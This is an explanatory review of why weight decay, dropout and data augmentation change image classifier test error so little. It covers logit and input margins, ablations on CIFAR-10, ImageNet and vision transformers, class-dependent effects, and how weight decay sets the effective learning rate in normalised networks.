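# Why explicit regularisation changes test error so little in image classifiers, and whether a regulariser can be designed to improve margins

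## What regularisation, test error and margins are

In machine learning, regularisation means techniques added to training so that a model does better on new data. These techniques are meant to reduce overfitting. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match its training examples exactly, including accidental patterns and mislabelled cases, and then do badly on new ones. The traditional remedy in statistics is to penalise complicated models. Neural networks that classify images usually have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, yet removing the standard remedies often makes them only slightly worse. Researchers have looked for part of the explanation in the margin, which measures how decisively a network gets each example right.

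### From pixels to a predicted class

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and then applies a simple fixed function to every result. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

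Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. To compute the loss, e is raised to the power of each logit and each result is divided by their total, which gives a probability for each class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e¹), or about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. The loss would be zero only if the probability were exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce.

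Stochastic gradient descent, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the "optimization workhorse" of modern machine learning, lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step uses a small random batch of training images, perhaps 128 of them. The computer works out the gradient g, the direction in which the batch's average loss rises fastest, and moves the weights w a short way in the opposite direction:

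w ← w − αg

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training images, and training commonly runs for dozens or hundreds of epochs.

Training error is the share of the training images that the finished network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among images not used in training, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the classifier. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network with 1% training error and 11% test error has a gap of 10 percentage points. A regulariser that raises this network's training error to 5% and leaves its test error at 11% narrows the gap to 6 points without making the classifier more accurate on new images. Large image networks often reach zero training error, and the gap then equals the test error. Some papers, including *Understanding deep learning requires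 rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), call the gap "generalization error", so readers comparing papers need to check which quantity is meant.

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, in the version described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Papers usually report the error on the validation images as test error. Guessing at random gives 90% test error on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. ImageNet results often include a "top-5" figure, which counts an answer as right if the correct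 class has one of the five largest logits.

### Why large models were supposed to need regularisation

The classical worry is easiest to see in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Fitting n training examples with d weights means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n and no example is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many solutions fit the labels exactly, and this would still be true if the labels were random. So fitting the training data is not enough to determine a good solution.

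Neural networks are in the same position. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is now the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that comes to 103,072 weights. The small version of Inception (a convolutional network design from Google) that they trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for every training image.

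Statistical learning theory bounds test error by the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the set of functions the model can compute and shrinks as the number of examples grows. One standard measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well these functions can match random labels. If they can match any labels perfectly, the extra term is as large as it can be and the bound guarantees nothing. A regulariser is supposed to make the bound useful by restricting training to a smaller set of functions. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a later update by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), describes regularisation as choosing the least complex solution when infinitely many agree with the data.

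The classical account holds up to a certain size of model. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, review the work on "double descent", in which test error gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can only just fit its training data, then improves again as the network grows further. Most present-day image classifiers are well past that size. Their size cannot fully explain why they do well, because a network of the same size can also fit random labels.

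### The common regularisers

Weight decay is the oldest of the regularisers in everyday use with neural networks and the one that matters most for what follows. At every training step it shrinks all the weights slightly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the rule, which they trace to Hanson and Pratt in 1988, as

w ← (1 − λ)w − αg

where λ is the decay rate. With λ = 0.00005, each step removes one part in 20,000 from every weight. That sounds negligible, but an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has 391 steps, and over those steps the shrinkage adds up to about 2%. The gradient pushes back, so the weights settle at a size where the two effects roughly balance.

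Under plain stochastic gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding the penalty (λ′/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's gradient is λ′w, so a step with learning rate α subtracts an extra αλ′w from the weights. Weight decay subtracts λw, so the two match when λ′ = λ/α. This is why many papers and libraries use "weight decay" and "L2 regularisation" interchangeably.

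The equivalence fails for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Adam divides the penalty's contribution too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed applying the decay separately from the gradient step, and this variant, AdamW, reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms in their image experiments. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. Most image experiments in this field use momentum, so "weight decay" there often means the penalty.

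For each training batch, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units in a hidden layer to zero. This discourages any unit from relying on a few particular others. At test time all the units are active.

Data augmentation may shift a training image, flip it left to right, crop it or change its brightness before each use, while keeping its label. The network therefore rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Unlike weight decay and dropout, augmentation adds knowledge from outside the data, for example that a cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right.

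Early stopping means ending training before the loss has gone as low as it can, usually when error on a set of held-out images stops improving. Those images need to be separate from the test set, because choosing the stopping point by test error makes the reported test error too low.

Batch normalisation is a layer that, for each unit, subtracts the batch's average output and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Its inventors meant it to speed up training, but it often lowers test error as well. Doubling all the weights that feed into the layer doesn't change its output, because the division cancels the doubling. This makes it harder to say what "small weights" means.

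Researchers disagree on which techniques count as explicit regularisation (added to training to limit overfitting) and which as implicit regularisation (a preference for some solutions that comes with the optimiser or the architecture). Zhang and colleagues class data augmentation, weight decay and dropout as explicit, and early stopping and batch normalisation as implicit. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, reserve "explicit" for techniques "specifically and solely designed to constrain the effective capacity" of a model, which excludes augmentation because it leaves capacity unchanged. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, define regularisation much more broadly, as any supplementary technique that aims to improve results on the test set.

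Whether augmentation counts as explicit regularisation affects how much explicit regularisation appears to help, because augmentation usually lowers test error by much more than weight decay does. Weight decay and dropout are explicit on all of these definitions, so the claim that explicit regularisation does little is best read as a claim about them.

### Logit margins and why they need normalising

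Training error is zero for any network that fits all its training images, so it is the same for a network that generalises well and one that has memorised random labels. Margins are a finer measure. The logit margin of an image is the logit of its correct class minus the largest other logit. With logits 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2 if the first class is correct and 3 − 5 = −2 if the second is. A negative margin always means the image is misclassified. The margins of all the training images, 50,000 in the case of CIFAR-10, form the margin distribution, which researchers usually plot as a curve.

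A larger raw margin does not necessarily mean a better classifier. Multiplying all the weights of the last layer, and any added constants, by 10 changes the logits in the example to 50, 30 and 10 and raises the margin from 2 to 20. The order of the logits stays the same for every image, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same test error.

The defect shows up in ordinary training because the cross-entropy loss does depend on scale. In the example, multiplying by 10 cuts the loss from 0.14 to about 0.000000002. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, long after the network classifies every training image correctly. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found that the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks grew throughout training. They also found that a network trained on the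 true labels had raw margins much like those of a network trained on random labels, although only the first had learned anything about images.

A normalised margin corrects for this by dividing the margin by a measure of the size of the weights. Suppose the last layer has size 4. The margin of 2 becomes 2/4 = 0.5, and after the multiplication by 10 it is 20/40, which is again 0.5. The other layers need the same correction. In a ReLU network with three layers and no added constants, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and dividing by the product of the three layers' sizes removes the 8. Bartlett and colleagues found that, with this correction, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins than the other network.

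The size of a layer can be measured by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, or by its spectral norm, the most by which its matrix can stretch any vector. Bartlett and colleagues divide margins by the spectral complexity, which is based on the spectral norm. The "normalised margins" in two papers may therefore have different divisors, and a regulariser that raises one version need not raise the other.

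### Margins measured in the image

The word "margin" also has another meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. The input margin is the smallest change to the image itself that alters the predicted class. A logit margin is a difference between scores, while an input margin is a distance between pictures. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the two are "very different" despite the similar names. A logit margin takes one run of the network and a subtraction. Finding the exact input margin of a deep network is computationally intractable, so researchers estimate it, typically with the approximation

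input margin ≈ logit margin ÷ (size of the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels)

The gradient here measures how fast the gap between the two leading scores changes as the pixels change. If the logit margin is 2 and the gradient has size 8, the estimated distance is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Multiplying the last layer by 10 gives 20 ÷ 80, which is still 0.25, so this rescaling inflates the logit margin but leaves the input margin unchanged. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) adds hidden margins, which are measured at a layer in the middle of the network.

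An image's logit margin and the network's sensitivity together give a guaranteed minimum for the input margin. Suppose the network's outputs for any two images differ by at most K times the difference between the images. A change of size s to an image then lowers its logit margin by at most 2Ks, so the predicted class stays the same as long as s is smaller than the logit margin divided by 2K. For example, an image with logit margin 2 in a network with K = 4 keeps its predicted class under any change smaller than 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25. The guarantee can be very loose, because K describes the worst case over all possible images and the network may be far less sensitive around real photographs.

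This link also suggests why margins might matter for test error. A new photograph of a cat differs from the cat photographs in the training set. If the training photographs have large margins relative to the network's sensitivity, that difference is less likely to make the network misclassify the new one. This is an intuition, and it leaves open whether deliberately increasing margins would make a network more accurate.

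Research from 2016 and 2017 left two questions open. Zhang and colleagues found that turning off weight decay reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks only slightly, which raised the question of why explicit regularisation changes test error so little. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) proposes that weight decay alters the course of training rather than limiting complexity. Bartlett and colleagues found that increasing weight decay did not visibly improve normalised margins, so it remained unclear whether a regulariser that did raise them would reduce test error.

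## Experiments that switch regularisers on and off

The simplest test of a regulariser is an ablation, in which researchers train the same network with and without the regulariser and compare test accuracy (100% minus the test error). In ablations by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of regularisation differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, weight decay never changed test accuracy by more than 1.56 percentage points. On ImageNet, removing every regulariser lowered a network's test accuracy by 18 points.

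### Weight decay and cropping on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10. Three were convolutional: the small Inception, the same network without its batch normalisation layers, and a small version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, which treat an image as a list of numbers and do not use information about which pixels are neighbours. One had a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other had three such layers. For Inception and AlexNet, they also switched random cropping on and off.

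| Network | Random cropping | Test accuracy without weight decay (%) | Test accuracy with weight decay (%) | Change (points) | Relative change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.31 | 89.05 | −0.26 | +2.4% |
| Inception | no | 85.75 | 86.03 | +0.28 | −2.0% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | 82.00 | 83.00 | +1.00 | −5.6% |
| AlexNet | yes | 79.66 | 81.22 | +1.56 | −7.7% |
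| AlexNet | no | 76.07 | 77.36 | +1.29 | −5.4% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | no | 52.39 | 53.35 | +0.96 | −2.0% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | no | 50.51 | 50.39 | −0.12 | +0.2% |

Every network in the table classified at least 99.8% of its training images correctly, with or without weight decay. Weight decay raised test accuracy in five of the seven pairs and lowered it in two. Random cropping raised test accuracy in all four comparisons, by 3.0 to 3.9 points, and batch normalisation raised it by 3.0 to 3.8. Architecture mattered far more. With no regulariser, Inception beat the three-layer perceptron by 33 points.

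The two losses and the smallest gain could all be noise. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.26 points is 26 images. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can easily disagree on hundreds of images. If there are 1,000 images that only one of the two classifies correctly, chance alone typically makes their scores differ by about √1,000, or 32 images. Zhang and colleagues list one accuracy for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs to measure this variation. The AlexNet gains are more credible because they are larger and are similar with and without cropping.

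How small an effect looks also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the errors. One percentage point is 2% of the errors at 50% test error, and 20% of the errors at 5% test error. AlexNet's gain of 1.56 points removed about one error in thirteen, which is modest but useful. An on/off comparison also tests only one strength of weight decay, and a network that gains nothing at that strength might gain at another.

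Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in much simpler linear models, which also fit the training labels exactly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, such a model had 1.2% test error, or 0.6% after a standard transformation of the images, and a penalty on the squared weights improved neither figure. On CIFAR-10, where the images were first passed through 32,000 random convolutional filters, the penalty cut test error from 17% to 15%, a larger gain than any in the table above.

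### The larger effect on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used Inception V3, a full-size network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and switched augmentation, dropout and weight decay on and off.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | 22.16 |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | 27.05 |
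| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 32.82 |
| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 40.20 |

On ImageNet, weight decay alone improved test accuracy by 7.38 points, nearly five times its best gain on CIFAR-10, and removed 18% of the errors. Augmentation alone improved it by 13.15 points. With all the regularisers on, test error was a little over half of what it was with all of them off. These results contradict the claim that explicit regularisation changes test error only slightly, although they come from the paper that made the claim famous.

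The gains from weight decay and augmentation overlap. Separately they add up to 20.5 points, but the two together with dropout brought only 18.0. Augmentation appears to provide part of the gain that weight decay provides alone. The table has no run with augmentation and weight decay but without dropout, so the size of the overlap is unknown. Adding both weight decay and dropout to augmentation brought another 4.89 points, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

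Early stopping overlaps with the other techniques too. The unregularised network's test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training before falling to 59.80%. With weight decay alone, the peak was 72.57%, almost equal to the final accuracy with augmentation alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding these peaks required looking at the test images, so the peaks overstate the benefit of early stopping. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

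These runs don't show why weight decay matters so much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. One possible cause is that ImageNet has fewer training images per class, about 1,300 compared with 5,000. The networks, image sizes and numbers of classes also differ, so the comparison can't isolate any single cause.

Zhang and colleagues emphasised how well the network generalised without any regulariser. Its top-1 accuracy was 59.80%, against 0.1% for guessing, and its top-5 accuracy was 80.38%, against 83.6% for the 2012 competition winner, which used regularisers. They concluded that a better architecture can bring larger gains than regularisation, and that regularisers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise. This conclusion is about what explains most of the accuracy, so it is compatible with regularisers removing almost half of the remaining errors.

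### Random labels with the regularisers on

The other half of the argument comes from an experiment with random labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of every training image with a random class and kept the images, network and optimiser settings the same. No rule connects the images to their new labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The small Inception reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random labels, and the two perceptrons fitted 100% and 99.34%. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. Test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

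Most of these runs had no explicit regularisation, but some used it. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels with no regulariser, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout. Test accuracy stayed near 0.1% throughout. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to converge.

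If a network trained with weight decay can still fit almost any labelling of a million images, the classical bounds on its test error remain almost uninformative. Weight decay at ordinary strengths therefore does not restrict these networks enough to explain why they generalise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. They based the first claim on networks that did well without it, and the second on networks that memorised random labels in spite of it. But whether a regulariser is necessary depends on how much test error one will accept, and 40% on ImageNet is high. A regulariser can also allow a network to memorise random labels, which it can fit no other way, and still lead it to a better solution when the labels follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe regularisation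 as "more of a tuning parameter" that often improves the final test error.

### Wider networks without regularisers

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had found part of this two years earlier in much smaller networks. For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), they trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels, increasing the number of hidden units without any explicit regulariser. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to fit every training image. Test error kept falling as they added more, although the classical account predicts that it should start rising somewhere beyond that size.

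The researchers tried to force the expected overfitting. To rule out the possibility that wider networks were better able to represent the true pattern, they relabelled the data with the predictions of a small trained network, so that a small network could represent the labels perfectly. Test error still fell as width grew. They then made 5% of those labels random, to give the wide networks noise to memorise, and found no significant overfitting. An optimiser that uses all the training images at once gave almost identical results, so the randomness of small batches does not seem to explain the lack of overfitting.

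Neyshabur and colleagues also compared networks with and without weight decay. They chose the decay strength by its error on separate validation images and averaged five repetitions, which makes this a fairer test than a single run at a single strength. Weight decay brought "a slight improvement", and wider networks still did better. However, each training set had only 2,000 images.

The paper also gives a short proof of what weight decay penalises in such a network, which suggests why extra width need not hurt. In a network with one output, each hidden unit has a vector of incoming weights u and a single outgoing weight v, and weight decay adds a penalty of ½(‖u‖² + v²) for it. Because the unit is a ReLU, halving u and doubling v leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change the penalty. If ‖u‖ = 4 and v = 1, the penalty is 8.5, and rescaling to ‖u‖ = 2 and v = 2 lowers it to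 4. This is the lowest penalty that any such rescaling can reach, and it equals the product ‖u‖ × |v|, which rescaling doesn't change. Minimising the loss with weight decay is therefore the same as minimising it with a penalty of ‖u‖ × |v| for every unit.

This penalty does not depend directly on the number of units. Splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, changes neither the output nor the total penalty. A network of any width can therefore have a small total, and Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that training keeps some measure of this kind small even without an explicit penalty. If so, explicit weight decay would have little further effect.

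### Augmentation in place of weight decay and dropout

On ImageNet, augmentation seemed to replace part of what weight decay does. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, argued that augmentation can replace all of it. They tested this on two convolutional networks that had set records when first published. The first, All-CNN, has 12 layers and 1.3 million weights in its CIFAR version. The second, a wide residual network, has 28 layers and 36.5 million weights. A longer study later that year added a third network, DenseNet.

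Hernández-García and König trained each network with weight decay and dropout at the strengths in its original paper, and again with neither. They trained each version without augmentation, with light augmentation (flips and small shifts) and with heavier augmentation (also rotation, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness). The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table lists the combined gain in test accuracy from weight decay and dropout, in percentage points, computed from the full results in their longer study.

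| Network and dataset | No augmentation | Light augmentation | Heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | +5.51 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | +8.51 | +1.59 | −0.66 |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | +1.56 | −0.44 | −1.22 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | +1.88 | +0.30 | +0.13 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | +3.51 | +0.50 | −0.34 |
| Wide residual network, ImageNet | −6.62 | −0.96 | −2.48 |

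Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout usually helped, and on CIFAR-100 they helped a great deal. With augmentation, the network did better without them in seven of the twelve cases, and they never raised accuracy by more than 1.59 points. Light augmentation alone raised All-CNN from 84.53% to 93.26% on CIFAR-10. So weight decay and dropout have a small effect at least partly because they are used alongside augmentation.

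Unusually, the regularisers lowered the accuracy of the wide residual network trained on ImageNet without augmentation by more than six points. The reported average gain excludes this result. The network trained for only 20 epochs on small crops, and the result conflicts with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose Inception V3 gained almost five points from weight decay and dropout on top of augmentation. The regularisers were probably at the wrong strength for that network and schedule, but on/off experiments cannot test this.

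Keeping hyperparameters fixed can bias a comparison for or against regularisation. Hernández-García and König kept the learning rates from the original papers, which had been tuned for networks with weight decay and dropout. They found that a higher learning rate worked better without regularisation and augmentation, so the fixed rates put their unregularised networks at a disadvantage. But they also kept the strengths of weight decay and dropout when they changed the networks, which could favour the unregularised versions. With light augmentation on CIFAR-10, a version of All-CNN with three more layers scored 85.04% with the regularisers and 93.46% without, and a version with three fewer layers scored 82.02% with them and 90.02% without. Hernández-García and König take this as proof that weight decay and dropout adapt badly to new conditions. The results are good evidence that both need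 retuning for each network, but weaker evidence about how well they work after retuning.

With less training data, the regularisers helped in some settings and hurt in others. When the networks were trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, without augmentation, weight decay and dropout raised All-CNN's accuracy from 60.97% to 67.19% and the wide residual network's from 60.39% to 70.73%, among the largest gains in the study. With light augmentation, the regularisers lowered the accuracy of both networks by two to three percentage points, and with only 500 images they lowered accuracy in every case. Hernández-García and König mainly compare each network with its own accuracy on the full data, and by that measure the gains at 5,000 images largely disappear.

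Regularisers can also interact so strongly that it makes little sense to speak of "the effect of weight decay". With batch normalisation and light augmentation, All-CNN scored 93.26% on CIFAR-10 with both weight decay and dropout, and the same with neither. With dropout alone it scored 77.20%, so adding weight decay to dropout raised accuracy by 16 points. In a version of All-CNN without batch normalisation, dropout alone scored 92.01% and both together 91.97%, so adding weight decay made almost no difference.

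Weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) was a poor guide to test error. In the wide residual network without explicit regularisation, heavier augmentation raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.56% to 95.47% and the weight norm from 139 to 170. Weight decay shrinks the norm by design, but augmentation improved accuracy more while increasing it. Batch normalisation complicates this comparison because much of the norm then has no effect on the output.

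### Effects that differ by class

A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes in individual classes that cancel out. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at many strengths of cropping and of weight decay, averaging 20 runs at each strength, far more than most ablations use. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes. Accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" as the smallest permitted crop shrank from the whole image to 8% of it.

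It is not very surprising that cropping harms some classes, because a small crop can cut out the part of a picture that identifies its class. Weight decay also affected classes unequally, even though it uses no knowledge of images. Statistical tests run separately for each class rejected, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that weight decay raises accuracy in 30.3% of classes on ResNet-50, 17.1% on DenseNet-121 and 78.8% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. For cropping, the shares were only 4.5% on ResNet-50 and 0.1% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Dropout, too, favoured some classes over others. The modest average effect of weight decay thus combines gains in some classes with losses or no change in others.

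Balestriero and colleagues estimated how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses when every class uses the same cropping range. It reached 77.14% with the standard range and 77.29% with the best single range. Picking the best range separately for each class would give 79.37%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because each class has only 50 test images and the best range was chosen on those same images, which favours ranges that did well by chance. It is also hard to reach in practice, because cropping images only in the classes that benefit still lowered accuracy in the other classes, even though the network never trained on cropped images of them.

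Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain why data augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture from the class "wheel", so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. The remedy is to crop the cars less, as leaving the wheels uncropped does not help. Adjusting augmentation for the classes that the network predicts by mistake, such as "car" here, raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

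Kirichenko and colleagues also found that much of the reported damage comes from the labels. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects or fit several classes, but the original labels allow only one answer. With corrected labels, which accept every reasonable answer, strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes by about 1 point on average instead of 5. Accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest cropping. They studied augmentation, so their correction does not directly address the uneven effects of weight decay, though ambiguous labels could inflate those in the same way.

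### Weight decay and cropping in current recipes

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, or ViTs, which split an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. They lack the convolutional network's built-in preference for local patterns, so they might depend more on regularisation.

*AlphaDecay* (2025) reports an ablation with ViT-tiny, a small transformer trained on ImageNet for 120 epochs. Test accuracy was 65.12% without weight decay and 66.97% with the better of two uniform strengths, which removes about 5% of the errors. A scheme that gives each part of the network its own decay strength reached 67.73%. Two other schemes for varying the strength did no better than uniform decay, and one of them, at its weaker setting, scored slightly below no decay. How the decay was spread over the network mattered about as much as whether it was used. The gain of roughly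 two points from uniform decay is larger than any gain from weight decay in the small CIFAR-10 networks of 2016, but much smaller than the seven-point gain on ImageNet without augmentation.

In preliminary experiments, *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found a small ViT much more sensitive to the strength of weight decay than the convolutional networks in the same study. When the decay was too strong, the ViT's training accuracy fell quickly along with its test accuracy, so it was underfitting. An on/off ablation at a badly chosen strength could therefore show weight decay greatly reducing the test accuracy of a network that milder decay would have improved.

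The largest recent sweep on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret. In *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures*, Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) trained 3,938 variants of 30 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, at seven strengths of weight decay. Mean accuracy was lowest with no weight decay, at 52.29%, against 53.76% to 55.79% at the other six strengths. The best single run, at 86.45%, also had no weight decay. However, each run lasted only five epochs, which leaves little time for overfitting, and the number of runs differed between strengths. Mateen and colleagues warn against reading an effect of weight decay into these figures.

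We now know more than we did in 2016 about how much runs vary by chance. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 copies of ViT-S/16, a transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet with three random seeds per setting. Where he lists a spread, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.01 to 0.29 points. Differences of a few tenths of a point between single runs are therefore uninformative at this scale, and researchers now tend to treat them that way. For instance, *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* describes the difference between 77.15% and 77.45% for two versions of an optimiser as negligible. The 1.85-point gain from uniform weight decay on ViT-tiny is much larger than this variation.

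Chou also shows how an experiment can miss a regulariser's effect by measuring it at only one point in training. He varied the smallest permitted crop from 2.5% to 25% of the image, where a smaller minimum means stronger augmentation. After 30 epochs the weakest setting was best, with 69.67% accuracy against 67.08% for the strongest. After 300 epochs the strongest was best, with 79.80% against 78.86% for the weakest. At 150 epochs all six settings were within 0.32 points of each other, so an ablation at 150 epochs alone would have suggested that the strength of cropping hardly matters.

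## Experiments on what weight decay does during training

Comparing networks trained with and without weight decay measures only their performance at the end of training, but weight decay acts at every step. Most modern image networks have normalisation layers, so the size of most of their weights has no effect on the function they compute. Weight decay therefore cannot work in these networks as it does in the classical account, where it restricts a network to simpler functions by keeping the weights small.

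### Weights whose size has no effect

Batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the weights w that feed into it, so the loss satisfies L(kw) = L(w) for every positive number k. Weights with this property are called scale-invariant.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that the penalty doesn't rule out any function in a normalised network, because scaling down the weights shrinks the penalty towards zero without changing the function the network computes. For example, if some w gives a low loss at a penalty of 10, dividing w by 100 gives exactly the same loss at a penalty of 0.001.

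The size of the weights still affects training, because it changes the gradient. Moving along w changes only its length, which doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating L(kw) = L(w) with respect to w gives k∇L(kw) = ∇L(w), so doubling the weights halves the gradient. If the gradient has size G when ‖w‖ = 1, rescaling w changes that size to G/‖w‖.

With learning rate η (α in the earlier formulas), a gradient step has length ηG/‖w‖. Since the step is perpendicular to w, it turns w through an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². The network's output depends only on the direction of w, so the pace of learning is set by η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate. At the same η, weights of norm 10 turn a hundred times more slowly than weights of norm 1. Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore speeds up training, which is the opposite of what one expects from a regulariser.

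### Where the weight norm settles

Without weight decay, the norm of scale-invariant weights can only grow. Each step adds a perpendicular piece to w, so by Pythagoras

new ‖w‖² = ‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss adds λw to the gradient, so each step also multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The product ηλ is tiny, and (1 − ηλ)² is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ. Then

new ‖w‖² ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

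The norm stops changing when the shrinkage, 2ηλ‖w‖², equals the growth, η²G²/‖w‖². Rearranging gives

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

and dividing η by ‖w‖² gives the effective learning rate at this equilibrium:

η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/G

Multiplying by G shows that w turns through √(2ηλ) radians at each step. This angle depends only on the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ, which the experimenter chooses.

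For example, let η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1. Then ‖w‖⁴ = 0.1/0.001 = 100 and ‖w‖² = 10. The effective learning rate is 0.1/10 = 0.01, and w turns by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, per step. At each step, the gradient update adds 0.01/10 = 0.001 to ‖w‖² and weight decay subtracts 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, so the norm stays constant. If we switch weight decay off and G stays at 1, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 0.02 per step. After 100 epochs of 391 steps, it reaches about 880, and the effective learning rate has fallen to 0.0034, about a third of its former value.

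The formula for the norm is the same as van Laarhoven's, apart from constants. His paper gives the resulting effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but his algebra leads to √(ηλ), which also fits his observation that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/λ.

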